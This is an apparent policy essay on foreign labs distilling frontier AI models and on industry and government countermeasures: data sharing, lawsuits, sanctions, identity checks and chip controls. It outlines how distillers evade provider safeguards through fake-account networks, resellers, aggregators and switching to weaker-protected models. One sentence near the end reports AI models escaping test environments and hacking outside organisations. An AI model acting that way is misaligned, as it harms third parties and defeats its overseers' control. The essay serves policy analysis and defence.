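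Pooling suspicion scores can also make an innocent customer look more suspicious. A company choosing between Claude, GPT and Gemini may send the same exam questions to all three and pay with the same card. Its combined suspicion score would rise just as a distiller's would, so a high combined score justifies an investigation but not, by itself, a ban.

### What clouds and aggregators know

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the request goes to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS can see the prompts, the customer's identity and network address, and how the account behaves over time. CNAS says Anthropic may see little or none of this. AWS guarantees customers that it does not share their inputs or the models' outputs with model providers. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want that guarantee, but it may leave Anthropic unable to look for distillation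 in this traffic.

AWS could look for it instead. But according to CNAS, privacy commitments may limit how a cloud company uses the data even internally, and its security, trust and safety, and sales teams may each have only some of the relevant information. Contracts between cloud companies and model developers can also leave unclear which one is responsible for stopping a campaign.

When requests come through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, the provider sees the prompts but may not know who sent them. Suppose Anthropic finds 10,000 suspicious requests in OpenRouter's traffic. It may be unable to tell whether they came from one customer or from 500, although OpenRouter could probably find out from its account records. CNAS says aggregators have no obligation to share this information. Aggregators also send each request to whichever model offers the best price or performance, which can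 split one customer's work among several providers without the customer planning it.

OpenRouter has a setting that restricts requests to models whose makers permit distillation. It helps honest developers follow the rules, but a distiller can leave it off. A distiller can also run free routing software such as LiteLLM on its own computers, and then no outside company holds the records that would connect its requests.

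### Moving to an easier target

OpenAI argued in its February memo that one lab can't stop distillation by strengthening its own protections, because distillers will turn to the least protected provider. When Claude Fable's cyber safeguards hindered Zhipu, it took answers from another American company's model instead and used an older Claude model to grade them. A provider's own older models can therefore also be the easier target.

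A distiller that switches providers may need new accounts and different prompts, and its second-choice model may be worse at the skill it wants. If only one model is good at a task, its provider can do a lot on its own to protect that skill. Once several models are about equally good, better defences at one provider mostly push the distiller to another. A somewhat weaker model may also be good enough, since OpenThoughts got better results from a teacher that scored below R1 on some benchmarks than from R1 itself.

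Because distillers can switch providers, a provider's own figures are hard to interpret. If extraction from Claude falls by 90% because distillers have moved to Gemini, Anthropic's defences have protected Claude, but the distillers may be getting as much data as before.

### What the companies share

The main channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement from March 2025 that covers information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Under "threats", members can exchange information about possible attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack.

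The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. Distillation qualifies if it spreads dangerous capabilities without safeguards, but a complaint about lost sales would not. This may give providers another reason to stress the safety argument.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information for detecting distillation. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. It didn't specify which indicators, but they could include the server addresses, payment details and repeated prompts that helped it link accounts.

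Little is known about the results of this sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. It says this has helped them make their models safer, but gives no figures. The clearest result for distillation is that industry partners' observations helped Anthropic decide who was responsible in some of its February cases, but this doesn't show that one company's warning helped another stop a campaign sooner.

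The largest campaign that any provider has disclosed, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude, ran from May to July, after the April report. DeepSeek sent its 12 million exchanges in July, and the campaign against OpenAI peaked the same month. Sharing may have helped the companies find these campaigns or limited their growth, but it didn't prevent them.

The Forum also lacked some important companies. xAI was not a member when CNAS published its report in June, although the agencies list its Grok models among those that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled. CNAS wants the Forum to admit xAI and let aggregators join its work on distillation. In February, the Forum had said it would try sharing information with outside companies, starting with other leading AI developers. Three of its members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run the biggest American clouds, but membership doesn't release them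 from promises to their cloud customers.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made sharing between companies one of their three immediate recommendations. They want companies to correlate activity across model providers, clouds and aggregators, as the three providers in the example would have had to do. According to ASIS International, the White House had already said in April that it planned to give American AI companies information about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate.

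### What holds sharing back

Competition law makes companies cautious about exchanging information with rivals. An agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on which customers to refuse could look like a boycott, even if every customer they refuse is a distiller. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to a House subcommittee, the Forum's executive director called for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share. Meserole added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, so the Forum's members were evidently still unsure what they could share two months after Bloomberg's report.

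Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) discuss a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

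Privacy law also complicates sharing. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law, restricts which customer messages and records American service providers may disclose. It lets a provider disclose them to protect its own "rights or property", but CNAS says it is unsettled how the law applies to industry-wide sharing. Anthropic might well be able to justify giving OpenAI the details of an account that is distilling Claude. It would be harder to justify sending the records of every customer who looks slightly unusual, yet the three-provider example depends on combining weak evidence from each company.

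CNAS suggests sharing hashes, short codes that software calculates from a text. By comparing hashes, two companies can discover that they hold the same text without showing it to each other. The model for this is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist content so that others can find and remove copies.

Matching prompts by hash would work well for the fixed prompt that Alibaba's software added to every request, if the companies hashed it separately from the question that followed. It would work badly for 10,000 rewordings of the data-analyst prompt, because changing even one word produces a completely different ordinary hash. A looser fingerprint based on meaning could match the variants, but it would also match more prompts from honest customers and reveal more about what they wrote.

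Companies also have commercial reasons to limit what they share. An indicator can reveal how a provider's detection works, and the more companies receive it, the more likely it is to leak to distillers. Detailed traffic records would also show rivals which tasks a provider's customers pay for. A company that spends months investigating a network may also hesitate to give the results to a competitor that has done no comparable work.

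Sharing warnings can also harm honest customers. A company that OpenAI bans by mistake can currently move its software to Claude or Gemini. If all three providers acted automatically on one another's warnings, a single mistake could shut the company out of all three. A provider that receives a warning can reduce this risk by checking its own records before closing an account.

### Whether providers have enough reason to act

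A distiller that pays the full price is a valuable customer because it buys a great deal. A provider that removes it loses the revenue, and one that adds identity checks also loses some honest customers who don't want to complete them. (Many of the accounts in these networks are less valuable than that. A shared subscription that runs all night can cost more to serve than it brings in, and a stolen card often ends in a refund.)

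Distillation also harms others besides the provider. A hypothetical identity check costs a provider $10 million a year in lost business, but prevents $6 million of losses to the provider and $8 million to everybody else, including rival providers and victims of cyberattacks. The check is worth having overall because it prevents $14 million of harm for $10 million, but it leaves the provider itself $4 million worse off.

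CNAS replies that model developers have strong incentives to prevent distillation, because they lose more by helping a competitor than they gain in extra API revenue. Their business depends on having better models than their rivals, which a cheap copy directly threatens. Their behaviour supports this, since OpenAI closes whole networks of accounts at the risk of angering paying subscribers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have protected their models' reasoning in ways that make their products less convenient.

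The reply is convincing for a company with a leading model, but such a company may still do too little. If Moonshot improves Kimi with Claude's answers, it takes customers from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, so Anthropic bears only part of even the commercial loss. A developer whose model is well behind has less to protect and may be reluctant to turn away heavy users, so it could easily become the least protected provider that OpenAI's memo warned about.

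Clouds and aggregators have less to lose. A cloud company can sell whichever models are popular, and the large American clouds also offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Aggregators earn more when they process more requests. But they need access to Claude, GPT and Gemini, which gives the providers some power over them. If Anthropic required OpenRouter to label every request with an anonymous code that stayed the same for each customer, Anthropic could group a customer's requests without learning who the customer was. OpenRouter might accept this to keep selling Claude. The codes would be most useful if several providers received the same ones.

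### Distillation without an account

Even perfect sharing among American companies would miss data that a lab obtains without opening accounts. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but that buying other people's conversations is much harder to prevent. When SenseTime bought logs of conversations with Claude, the people who wrote the prompts may have had nothing to do with distillation, in which case a list of distillers' accounts would not have included theirs.

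A lab can also use an open-weight model as the teacher. It can download the published weights and run the model on its own computers, where nobody else sees the prompts or can cut off access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on distillation counts this as authorised when the model has a permissive licence, so in many cases the lab isn't breaking any rule.

An open-weight teacher can also supply more information than an API. The lab can record the teacher's full reasoning, because defences that hide or summarise it don't apply. It can also record the probability of every possible next token, which allows distillation as Hinton and his colleagues originally described it, and can even train the student on the teacher's internal activations.

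Distilling from an open-weight model has two disadvantages. The lab has to supply the chips to run the teacher, whereas an API uses the provider's, and the lab can learn only from models that someone has published. A Chinese lab short of chips may therefore still prefer to buy Claude's answers, especially if Claude can do something that no open-weight model does well. Claude loses that advantage when an open-weight model gains the same skill, which can happen if another lab distills it from Claude and publishes the result.

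## What government rules could add

A provider that identifies a foreign company distilling its model can close the company's accounts and sue. Closing the accounts doesn't recover the outputs the company has already collected, and the company can open new accounts. A lawsuit could in principle achieve more, because a court can award damages, order the company to stop and make it hand over records of what it trained on. But every available legal claim has a weakness, and most of the likely defendants are in China.

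### What a provider could claim in court

Breach of contract is the simplest claim, since the terms forbid training competing models. However, it works only against someone who accepted the terms. In an account network, that person is often an account merchant or a fake identity, and a lab that bought access from a reseller may never have accepted them. To win against such a lab, the provider would have to show that the reseller acted for the lab, or that the lab deliberately got the reseller to break the terms. The provider would also have to quantify its loss. If the lab paid for its tokens, the loss is the business that later went to the lab's model, and the provider would need to show how much of that model's appeal came from training on the provider's answers.

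American copyright law can also override a contract claim that is really a complaint about copying. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken the site's terms of service by copying lyrics. In 2024 a judge in California dismissed contract claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, partly for a similar reason. A provider could argue that its customers opened accounts and made promises that went beyond not copying, but it might still lose.

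The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, lets victims sue people who use a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, ruling that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate hadn't broken this law, because the officer was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer with a genuine account who trains a rival model on Claude's answers has probably only broken a contract.

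Fake accounts strengthen a computer-misuse claim against distillers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that computer-misuse charges may fit better than trade-secret charges, because the distillers used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. Bans may also help. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had broken the federal computer-misuse law by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A provider that formally told Moonshot to stay away would therefore have a better case over any account Moonshot opened afterwards.

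A trade-secret claim is difficult because providers sell their answers to almost anyone. Courts have not settled whether a large collection of such answers can be a secret, but a 2020 ruling by a federal appeals court helps providers. Compulife, an American company, let the public look up life insurance quotes one at a time, and a competitor's hired programmer used software to collect more than 43 million of them. The court ruled that taking so many could be theft of a trade secret even though anyone could see each quote. Hidden reasoning traces should be easier to protect, since providers encrypt them and train their models not to reveal them. The provider would still have to link the stolen text to the rival's model, which 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) identifies as the main difficulty with trade-secret law.

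Copyright is the weakest claim. American copyright protects only works with a human author, and the providers' own terms give the customer whatever rights exist in the outputs. A provider that accused a rival of infringement for training on its text would also be arguing against the fair-use argument it relies on in its own disputes with novelists. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that it is far from clear who ultimately owns the data in AI systems.

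A provider that won a lawsuit might still struggle to collect damages, because Chinese courts only occasionally enforce American judgments. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, has more to lose from an American judgment than DeepSeek, which has little business in the United States. A trial could also require Anthropic to show the defendant how it traced the accounts, a method it has so far kept secret.

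Prosecutors may also be able to bring charges. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and related payments may be money laundering. But an indictment has little effect on someone who stays in China.

A lawsuit can still be useful if it recovers no damages. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the people behind a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers had used the service to make deepfake images of people without their consent. Microsoft named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, and a court allowed it to seize a website the service depended on. The seizure disrupted one reseller, but distillers buy from a market with many resellers, most of whom could replace a website in a day.

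### Accusations without penalties

Governments can impose penalties that no court would award a provider, such as cutting a lab off from American chips or banks. So far, the American government has mostly made accusations. In a White House memo of 23 April 2026, Kratsios accused foreign companies of industrial-scale distillation and described it as a national security threat. He also promised help for American companies and measures to hold the foreign ones accountable. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the memo as a way to coordinate against the attacks. Each provider sees only part of a campaign, so the memo will have helped if agencies tell Google, for example, what they know about a network that Anthropic has found. But a memo can't create an offence,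 and this one didn't oblige companies to do anything.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September by naming six companies, but their recommendations are also voluntary. In July, a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Almost three months later, the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight lab for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

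### Bills to name and punish distillers

The main bill on the subject is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283), which the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. 虎嗅网 reported in July that the House had passed the bill, apparently mistaking the committee's vote for the full chamber's. In June Huizenga filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee that contained the same definition of a distiller. Such amendments are a common way to add a pending bill to a larger one.

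Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government on 15 November to pass H.R. 8283, which was then still a proposal. An obvious way to pass it would be to add it to the annual defence bill, whose negotiated text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, lists three technology bills that Congress has added to the defence bill. H.R. 8283 isn't one of them, and all three restrict exports of chips or chipmaking machines. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then has to start again.

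H.R. 8283 deals with "model extraction attacks" on closed-source models, whose weights stay private and which customers reach through an API or app the owner controls. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 8283*, an attack consists of querying such a model to replicate it or train a competitor while evading the owner's access controls. The text that the U.S. Congress published in April covers only foreign companies. It includes those that are based in a "country of concern", have a parent there or take direction from such a company, as well as any other foreign company that attempts an attack. A start-up in Paris that distilled Claude through fake accounts could therefore qualify without any link to China.

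The bill would have the State Department repeatedly assess who is carrying out these attacks and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The committee that manages the Commerce Department's trade blacklist would then have to decide whether to add each company, and the president could freeze its assets. FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for a tough line on China, endorsed the bill partly because it thinks distillation lets Chinese companies get around the limits on chip exports.

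The bill addresses the lack of a penalty but would do little about late detection. PolicyRisk's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* gives the government 180 days to complete its first assessment and 210 days to report to Congress. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first names might not appear until 30 July. Zhipu sent Claude more than 3 million requests in ten days. A list that arrives months later can still discourage future campaigns, but it would be too late to interrupt one that short.

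Critics object to the evidence behind such a list as well as its definitions. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reported concerns that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so Anthropic could widen the reach of a federal sanction by editing its terms. The suggested remedy is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This seems a clear improvement, since every campaign that providers have described in detail would still qualify. It would also help protect the Chinese academics who use shadow APIs for their papers. They have evaded a regional restriction, and some may train small open models on the answers, but this is not industrial-scale theft.

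何 also reported that critics want a public summary of the evidence against every company on the list, because the government might otherwise just repeat what AI companies had told it. The agencies' advisory gave impossible dates for DeepSeek, and a public summary would let a company point out such a mistake before it lost access to American goods. The same critics want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

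*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 22 October 2026) describes a less ambitious bill. It would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write guidance for companies under attack, but it wouldn't punish anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI may have little to learn from the guidance. A smaller developer without its own investigators could benefit more, and distillers would then have fewer easy targets to move to.

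### Trade blacklists and sanctions

The Commerce Department can act without a new law by putting a company on its Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company American goods, software or technology, and Commerce usually refuses. The department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. According to an article in Just Security, the public record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets that standard.

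According to CNAS, Commerce doesn't treat answers from an API as an export that it controls, so listing Moonshot might not make it illegal for American companies to answer its requests. They would have to screen for Moonshot, though, and might avoid it. In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese buyers, but a listed lab would lose any chance of buying them legally.

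Zhipu's case shows that a listing may achieve little. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu still ran its ten-day campaign against Claude in June 2026. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, which is the source for the developer's finding, still recommended penalising companies that extract models.

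This is one case, and Zhipu might have done even better with legal access to chips. But it had already lost that access, so the list could no longer deter it from distilling. A shortage of chips may also have made Claude's answers more valuable to Zhipu.

Listed companies can also trade through new subsidiaries. Research by the risk intelligence company Kharon, cited in Just Security, found that some listed companies set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. A Commerce Department rule would automatically extend listings to companies at least 50% owned by a listed one, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

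The president can do much more under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) by declaring a national emergency. CNAS proposes an order with two tools. A services ban would forbid American companies from selling cloud computing or model access to a named lab. Full blocking sanctions would freeze the lab's American assets and forbid almost all dealings with it and its majority-owned subsidiaries.

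CNAS and Just Security both propose escalating gradually, but with different first steps. CNAS would first impose full sanctions on the resellers involved in documented campaigns and a services ban on the labs, then fully sanction the labs if they didn't stop. Just Security would first put the labs on the Entity List. Next, it would ban renting them American computing power for training and sanction the resellers and individual executives and engineers. Full sanctions on the labs would come last. It argues that a lab under maximum sanctions from the start would have no reason to change, so each step should come with clear conditions for lifting it.

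I find CNAS's starting point more persuasive for disrupting campaigns, because several labs may depend on the same reseller. But resellers already budget for losing accounts, and CNAS reports that one, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its expenses. American banking sanctions may barely affect an anonymous reseller paid in yuan, though they would certainly affect Alibaba.

Sanctions would also expose American companies to fines, because the Treasury can fine a company for dealing with a sanctioned customer even if the company didn't know who the customer was. If the government fully sanctioned Moonshot, and Moonshot bought Claude through 5,000 fake accounts, Anthropic could be fined, although the Treasury takes a company's precautions into account. That risk would give cloud companies and aggregators, which lose little from distillation, a strong reason to check their customers. They would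 also have a reason to turn away any customer they had doubts about, such as a small Singaporean firm with Chinese investors.

IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials", and judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A lab might challenge restrictions in court by arguing that Claude's answers are information. Under the Treasury's regulations, the exemption doesn't cover material that doesn't yet exist at the time of the deal. That seems to describe an answer Claude has yet to write, but no court has decided the point for an AI model.

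### Mandatory identity checks

A law requiring identity checks could make fake accounts more expensive, which none of these penalties does. It would cover the providers and aggregators that have the least reason to check customers voluntarily. It would also help where a check is worthwhile for society but loses the provider money, because competitors couldn't win customers by skipping the check.

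In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. But the draft defined cloud services as computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. Someone who sends questions to Claude can't do that, so a rule with that definition would probably miss most distillation through an API. A rule for model access would have to explicitly include APIs, subscriptions and aggregators.

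The effect of a universal identity check would depend on the price of a borrowed identity. If each of the roughly 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba had needed a real person's identity, rented for $10, the operators would have paid $250,000 more, or less than a cent for each of their 28.8 million exchanges. If checks cost $1 each and 10 million honest customers had to pass them, the public would pay $10 million to add $250,000 to the operators' costs. These prices are invented, but the example suggests that a universal check is a poor bargain unless identities are expensive to rent.

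A narrower, less burdensome law could require thorough checks only on businesses that resell access and customers who buy very large amounts of it. A reseller would have to know who its biggest users were, but a student who asks twenty questions a day could stay anonymous. Distillers could respond by using more small accounts, as they can with voluntary checks.

### Controls on chips and remote access

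A lab needs computing power to train a model on distilled answers, so the government can also limit what the lab does with them by restricting access to chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, wherever the data centre is. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

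Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

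Such a limit affects some uses of distilled data much more than others. The s1 paper describes fine-tuning a model on 1,000 examples in under half an hour with 16 H100s, far below the threshold. Large-scale reinforcement learning needs far more computing power, so chip controls mainly restrict that kind of training. They don't make it harder to collect a teacher model's answers, and a lab with fewer chips has more reason to collect them.

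The rule targets rented chips and servers, not answers from a model that an American company runs. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, could close that gap. CNAS says the act would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access through cloud services and model APIs, so an Entity List entry could become a ban on selling Claude to the listed company. Anthropic already refuses to sell to Chinese companies, so the ban would matter more for providers and clouds with looser rules. It might do little to stop a lab that already lies about its identity to get around company rules.

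### Legal protection for sharing data

CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce competition law, to state that AI companies may share signs of distillation with each other. This change would help detection most directly and would be one of the cheapest to make. In 2014, the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the following year. Neither clearly covers distillation, because it involves abusing an ordinary commercial service rather than malware or a break-in.

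Parallel guidance would cover privacy law. Under CNAS's proposal, companies could share account details, network addresses, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts, but not personal information about legitimate users. That would help three providers discover that they were each seeing part of the same network. But guidance can only explain exceptions the law already contains, and it wouldn't release Amazon from its privacy promises to cloud customers.

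The government could share its own intelligence with AI companies. CNAS wants the NSA to tell them which organisations are behind anonymous accounts and how reseller networks are structured. A provider can see that a shell company bought access but may not be able to learn who controls it. An intelligence agency might. Few people at AI companies have the security clearance to read such intelligence, so CNAS suggests giving clearances to a small number of investigators and removing classified details from what everyone else receives.

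| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it would help with | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memo | Issued 23 April | Each provider's partial view | No penalty; cheap identities |
| September advisory | Published; voluntary | Partial view; late detection, if companies follow it | No penalty beyond publicity |
| H.R. 8283 | Passed committee 43–0; not law by mid-November | Lack of a penalty | Late detection; cheap identities |
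| NIST guidance bill | Proposal reported in October | Late detection at smaller providers | No penalty |
| Entity List | Zhipu listed in 2025 for other reasons; no lab listed for distillation by mid-October | Lack of a penalty | API access; new subsidiaries |
| IEEPA sanctions | Proposed by CNAS and Just Security | Lack of a penalty; weak incentives for clouds and aggregators | Anonymous resellers; late detection |
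| Mandatory identity checks | Commerce proposed a cloud rule in 2024 | Cheap identities; weak incentives | Rented and stolen identities |
| Remote-access chip rule | In force since 19 November | Large-scale training on the stolen data | Collection of the data |
| Legal protection for sharing | Proposed | Partial view; late detection | Cloud companies' promises to customers; no penalty |

### The dispute over government action

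Anthropic has pressed hardest for chip controls. In July it urged the government to tighten them and said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026). OpenAI has asked for other help, including shared intelligence and best practices for defence. Just Security supports those measures but thinks they won't deter anyone, because a distiller caught by a provider still faces almost no consequences. AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) argued in October that the administration already has several tools it could use.

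The providers have a clear commercial interest. Chip controls hurt every Chinese competitor, including those that have never opened a fake account, so they protect Anthropic more than a remedy for distillation alone would. That doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong, but distillation is a less direct reason for chip controls than the company implies. If rivals are catching up by copying answers, the obvious remedy is to make copying harder. The better argument for chip controls is that a lab needs chips to make good use of what it has copied.

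Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes another motive. Anthropic and its allies expect AI to start speeding up its own development soon, and argue that the United States can slow down for safety only if China does too. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, has taken the other side, arguing that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner. Both companies have obvious interests, Nvidia in selling chips and Anthropic in limiting those sales.

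Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the American lead over China in computing power in 2027, from six times to twelve times. By 2030, the lead could grow to 17 times or shrink to five, depending mainly on how many chips China can make for itself.

Any penalty could also provoke retaliation. Beijing threatened countermeasures in September, Martindale reported. American labs sell little in China, so Just Security expects any serious retaliation to involve exports of critical minerals. The United States can barely refine some of the heavy rare earths it needs, so a dispute over distillation could affect factories that have nothing to do with AI. Rhodium thinks fear of retaliation will help keep the government from committing fully to either strict controls or a deal.

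Hansen argues for acting despite the risks, because keeping new technology from foreign rivals would give American companies more time to make theirs safe. American models had recently broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. The argument depends on distillation mattering a great deal to those rivals, which nobody has established. Toner's warning about legitimate activity also matters more for laws than for company policies, because a company wrongly placed on a federal list loses every American supplier at once.

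### Whether companies or governments could manage alone

A simple model of deterrence, based on the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, helps to test both extremes. A lab has reason to distil if

G > C + pF

where G is what the answers are worth to it, C is what they cost to collect, p is the chance that a government punishes it and F is the size of the punishment. Providers can raise C with bans and identity checks, and they can lower G by hiding reasoning. Only a government or a court can raise F much above zero.

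Suppose a lab spends $3 million on a campaign to collect answers worth $50 million. If providers made the campaign ten times as expensive, the lab would still gain $20 million. If they also reduced the value of the answers to $25 million, it would lose $5 million and should give up without any new law. Company enforcement could therefore make rules unnecessary for a provider that does both well. That argument is much less convincing for the industry as a whole, because the lab can switch to whichever good model has the weakest defences. If company enforcement were enough, the campaigns should also have stopped after months of bans, but they continued through the summer of 2026.

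A penalty could change the lab's decision without any increase in C. With the original figures, the expected punishment pF would have to exceed $47 million. That requires a penalty of more than $470 million if the chance of punishment is 10%, or more than $94 million if it is 50%. Better evidence would raise that chance, so a smaller penalty could deter the lab, with less risk of ruining a company that did nothing wrong.

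Most of that evidence comes from the providers, and CNAS acknowledges that the government lacks the companies' detailed view. If providers stopped looking, the chance of being caught (p) would fall close to zero, and even an enormous penalty (F) would deter almost nobody. An intelligence agency might still learn about a campaign from a source inside a lab, but it would struggle to prove it in public.

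Unlike the other rules, chip controls and universal identity checks work without anyone knowing who is distilling, so they also apply to people who aren't. A Chinese lab that wrote all its own training data would lose its chips along with Moonshot, and a customer in Ohio would have to show a passport because someone in Beijing had used a rented one.
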